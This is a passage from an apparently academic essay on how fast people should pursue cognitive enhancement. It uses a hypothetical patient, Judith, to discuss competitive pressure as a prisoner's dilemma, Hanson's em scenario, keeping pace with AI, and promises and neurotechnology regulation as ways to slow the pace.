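Even if Judith settles on a sensible pace, she may find it hard to keep. Agar and McDonald warn that radical enhancement may soon follow moderate enhancement. Many proposals for gradual growth, including weak transhumanism, depend on a long pause after each improvement while people get used to it. But if the technique behind a moderate improvement also works at a higher dose, a clinic could start selling the radical version almost immediately.

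Current work gives little indication of how soon radical enhancement might arrive. GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement*, a forecast from a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, describes an immediate focus on implants that treat conditions such as depression by reading and regulating brain states. It expects such technologies to extend our minds eventually, which could take decades. Agar and McDonald's warning is also about how soon radical enhancement could arrive, but people don't have to use it as soon as it exists. Whether they do will depend partly on what they lose by waiting.

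Suppose Judith and an equally capable colleague want the same job. Judith takes the century route and her colleague takes the overnight one. Ten years later Judith has 1.26 times her original capacity, and her colleague is about eight times as capable as she is. If the job goes to the more capable of the two, Judith has to hurry or give it up. But if both hurry, neither gains an advantage, and both lose whatever a slower pace would have protected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, yet both would prefer neither hurrying to both hurrying.

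This pressure affects only some of the reasons for enhancement. Judith can enjoy a symphony just as much if her colleague hears more in it. She has to keep up only where the benefit depends on being ahead of other people, or at least not far behind them.

Hanson's scenario shows how strong the pressure could become in a competitive economy, where output might double every few weeks. Ems who ran at less than 1,000 times human speed would see their jobs change before their careers ended. He expects speeds to cluster into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below, with higher status for the faster ones. Slow minds could still survive, since ems could retire cheaply at low speeds and ordinary humans would live comfortably on the margins. But Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so he is describing what might happen if nobody coordinated.

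Some people think the rivals will be machines. Turner and Schneider quote Elon Musk's remark that humans can avoid being outmoded by AI through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". If the machines' abilities doubled every year, the tenfold gain from Judith's treatment would keep her level with them for only another 3.3 years. To keep up after that, she would have to double her capacity every year, often before she had absorbed the last change or seen its slower side effects. If an artificial component did most of the thinking, it might be keeping up while Judith was not. People would do better to share in what the machines produced, or to slow the machines down.

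A real emergency could still justify haste. In his letter to Danaher, even Agar says that people should have posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid the apocalypse. Fear of falling behind at work doesn't come close to meeting that condition.

### Promises, shared norms and law

Judith could try to hold herself to a slow pace. Bostrom allows that if someone solemnly promised herself never to become posthuman, it might be bad to break that promise, and Judith could make a similar promise about speed. She would do better to make it to her sister, because she could release herself from a private vow whenever it became inconvenient. Only her sister could release her from the promise, though it would be less useful after her sister died.

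A group of friends could also agree to enhance themselves at the same pace. They would have company at each level and wouldn't have to race one another. But someone outside the group could still take their jobs, and social pressure could just as easily push people to speed up. Turner and Schneider imagine schools, employers or governments requiring certain enhancements. Transhumanists insist that enhancement should be optional, but under such requirements a person who wanted to go slowly would have little choice.

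A law could bind people who would never join such an agreement. The main objection is that it would limit their freedom to change themselves. Bostrom (2005) explains in *In defense of posthuman dignity* that transhumanists want individuals to have broad discretion over which enhancements they use. He accepts that not all change is progress, but a person can have the right to make a bad choice.

This objection is strong when the law's only purpose is to protect Judith from herself. Most of the goods that slow growth might protect are hers, and she may care about some of them less than legislators do. Her sister may suffer too, but we don't forbid people to emigrate or divorce because their relatives will miss them. The case for a law is stronger when people are hurrying only because others are. A speed limit could then let most of them grow at the pace they wanted, though it would still hold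 back anyone who had her own reasons to go fast.

Lawmakers could reduce that problem by regulating clinics and employers instead of patients. They could require evidence of safety before a clinic sold a treatment, impose a waiting period between treatments, and stop employers from demanding that workers get them. They should make an exception for patients who would die waiting.

Bublitz et al. (2025) take a similar approach, proposing precautionary rules for consumer neurotechnology that vary with the risk. They argue that people can't make an informed decision while the effects are so uncertain, and their proposal mainly aims to improve what people know. This partly answers the objection about freedom. If nobody can tell Judith what a treatment will do to her, a law that requires the clinic to find out helps her choose.

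The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* recommends that the European Commission adopt risk-based rules for devices that connect brains to computers, including those people use for enhancement or recreation. It also examines the ethical concept of "identity integrity". Such a concept might one day support a limit on how fast a device may change someone, but lawmakers would have to decide which kind of identity they meant, because a rule that protected a person's life story would differ from one that protected her survival.

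Other recent work is more concerned with how fast the technology advances than with how fast a person changes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards Inclusive EU Governance of Neurotechnologies* argues that fragmented regulations can't keep up with rapid advances, and calls for adaptive, forward-looking rules. GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* lists cognitive enhancement among the developments most likely to test existing governance. Pintarelli (2026) thinks well-designed regulation can help innovation instead of holding it back.

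Privacy is another common concern. Geneva Academy's *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* (2026) discusses how neurotechnologies, including those for cognitive enhancement, could affect the right to privacy. CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data* reports that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana already regulate the collection and use of neural data. Judith would want that protection on either route, but it wouldn't make the clinic slow down.

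A country that set a speed limit would face the same dilemma as Judith and her colleague. The European Brain Council complains in *A European Strategy for Neurotechnology* (2026) that the subject is largely absent from the European Union's political agenda while the United States and China "move with growing ambition". A government that feared falling behind would be reluctant to hold back its own citizens, and if it did hold them back, Judith could fly to a clinic abroad. An international agreement would be hard to enforce, because a country could hide its fastest minds.

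It may be easier to slow down only the first users than everybody. If the early patients went slowly and the clinic published what happened to them, later ones could go faster with less risk. Hanson expects ems to learn about their own futures by watching older copies of themselves in the same jobs, and Judith could learn something from earlier patients, though they would resemble her less. She would still need time to absorb each change and to bring her sister along. But she would have a selfish reason to wait, because later patients would get safer treatment, and the clinic would have to find somebody willing to go first.
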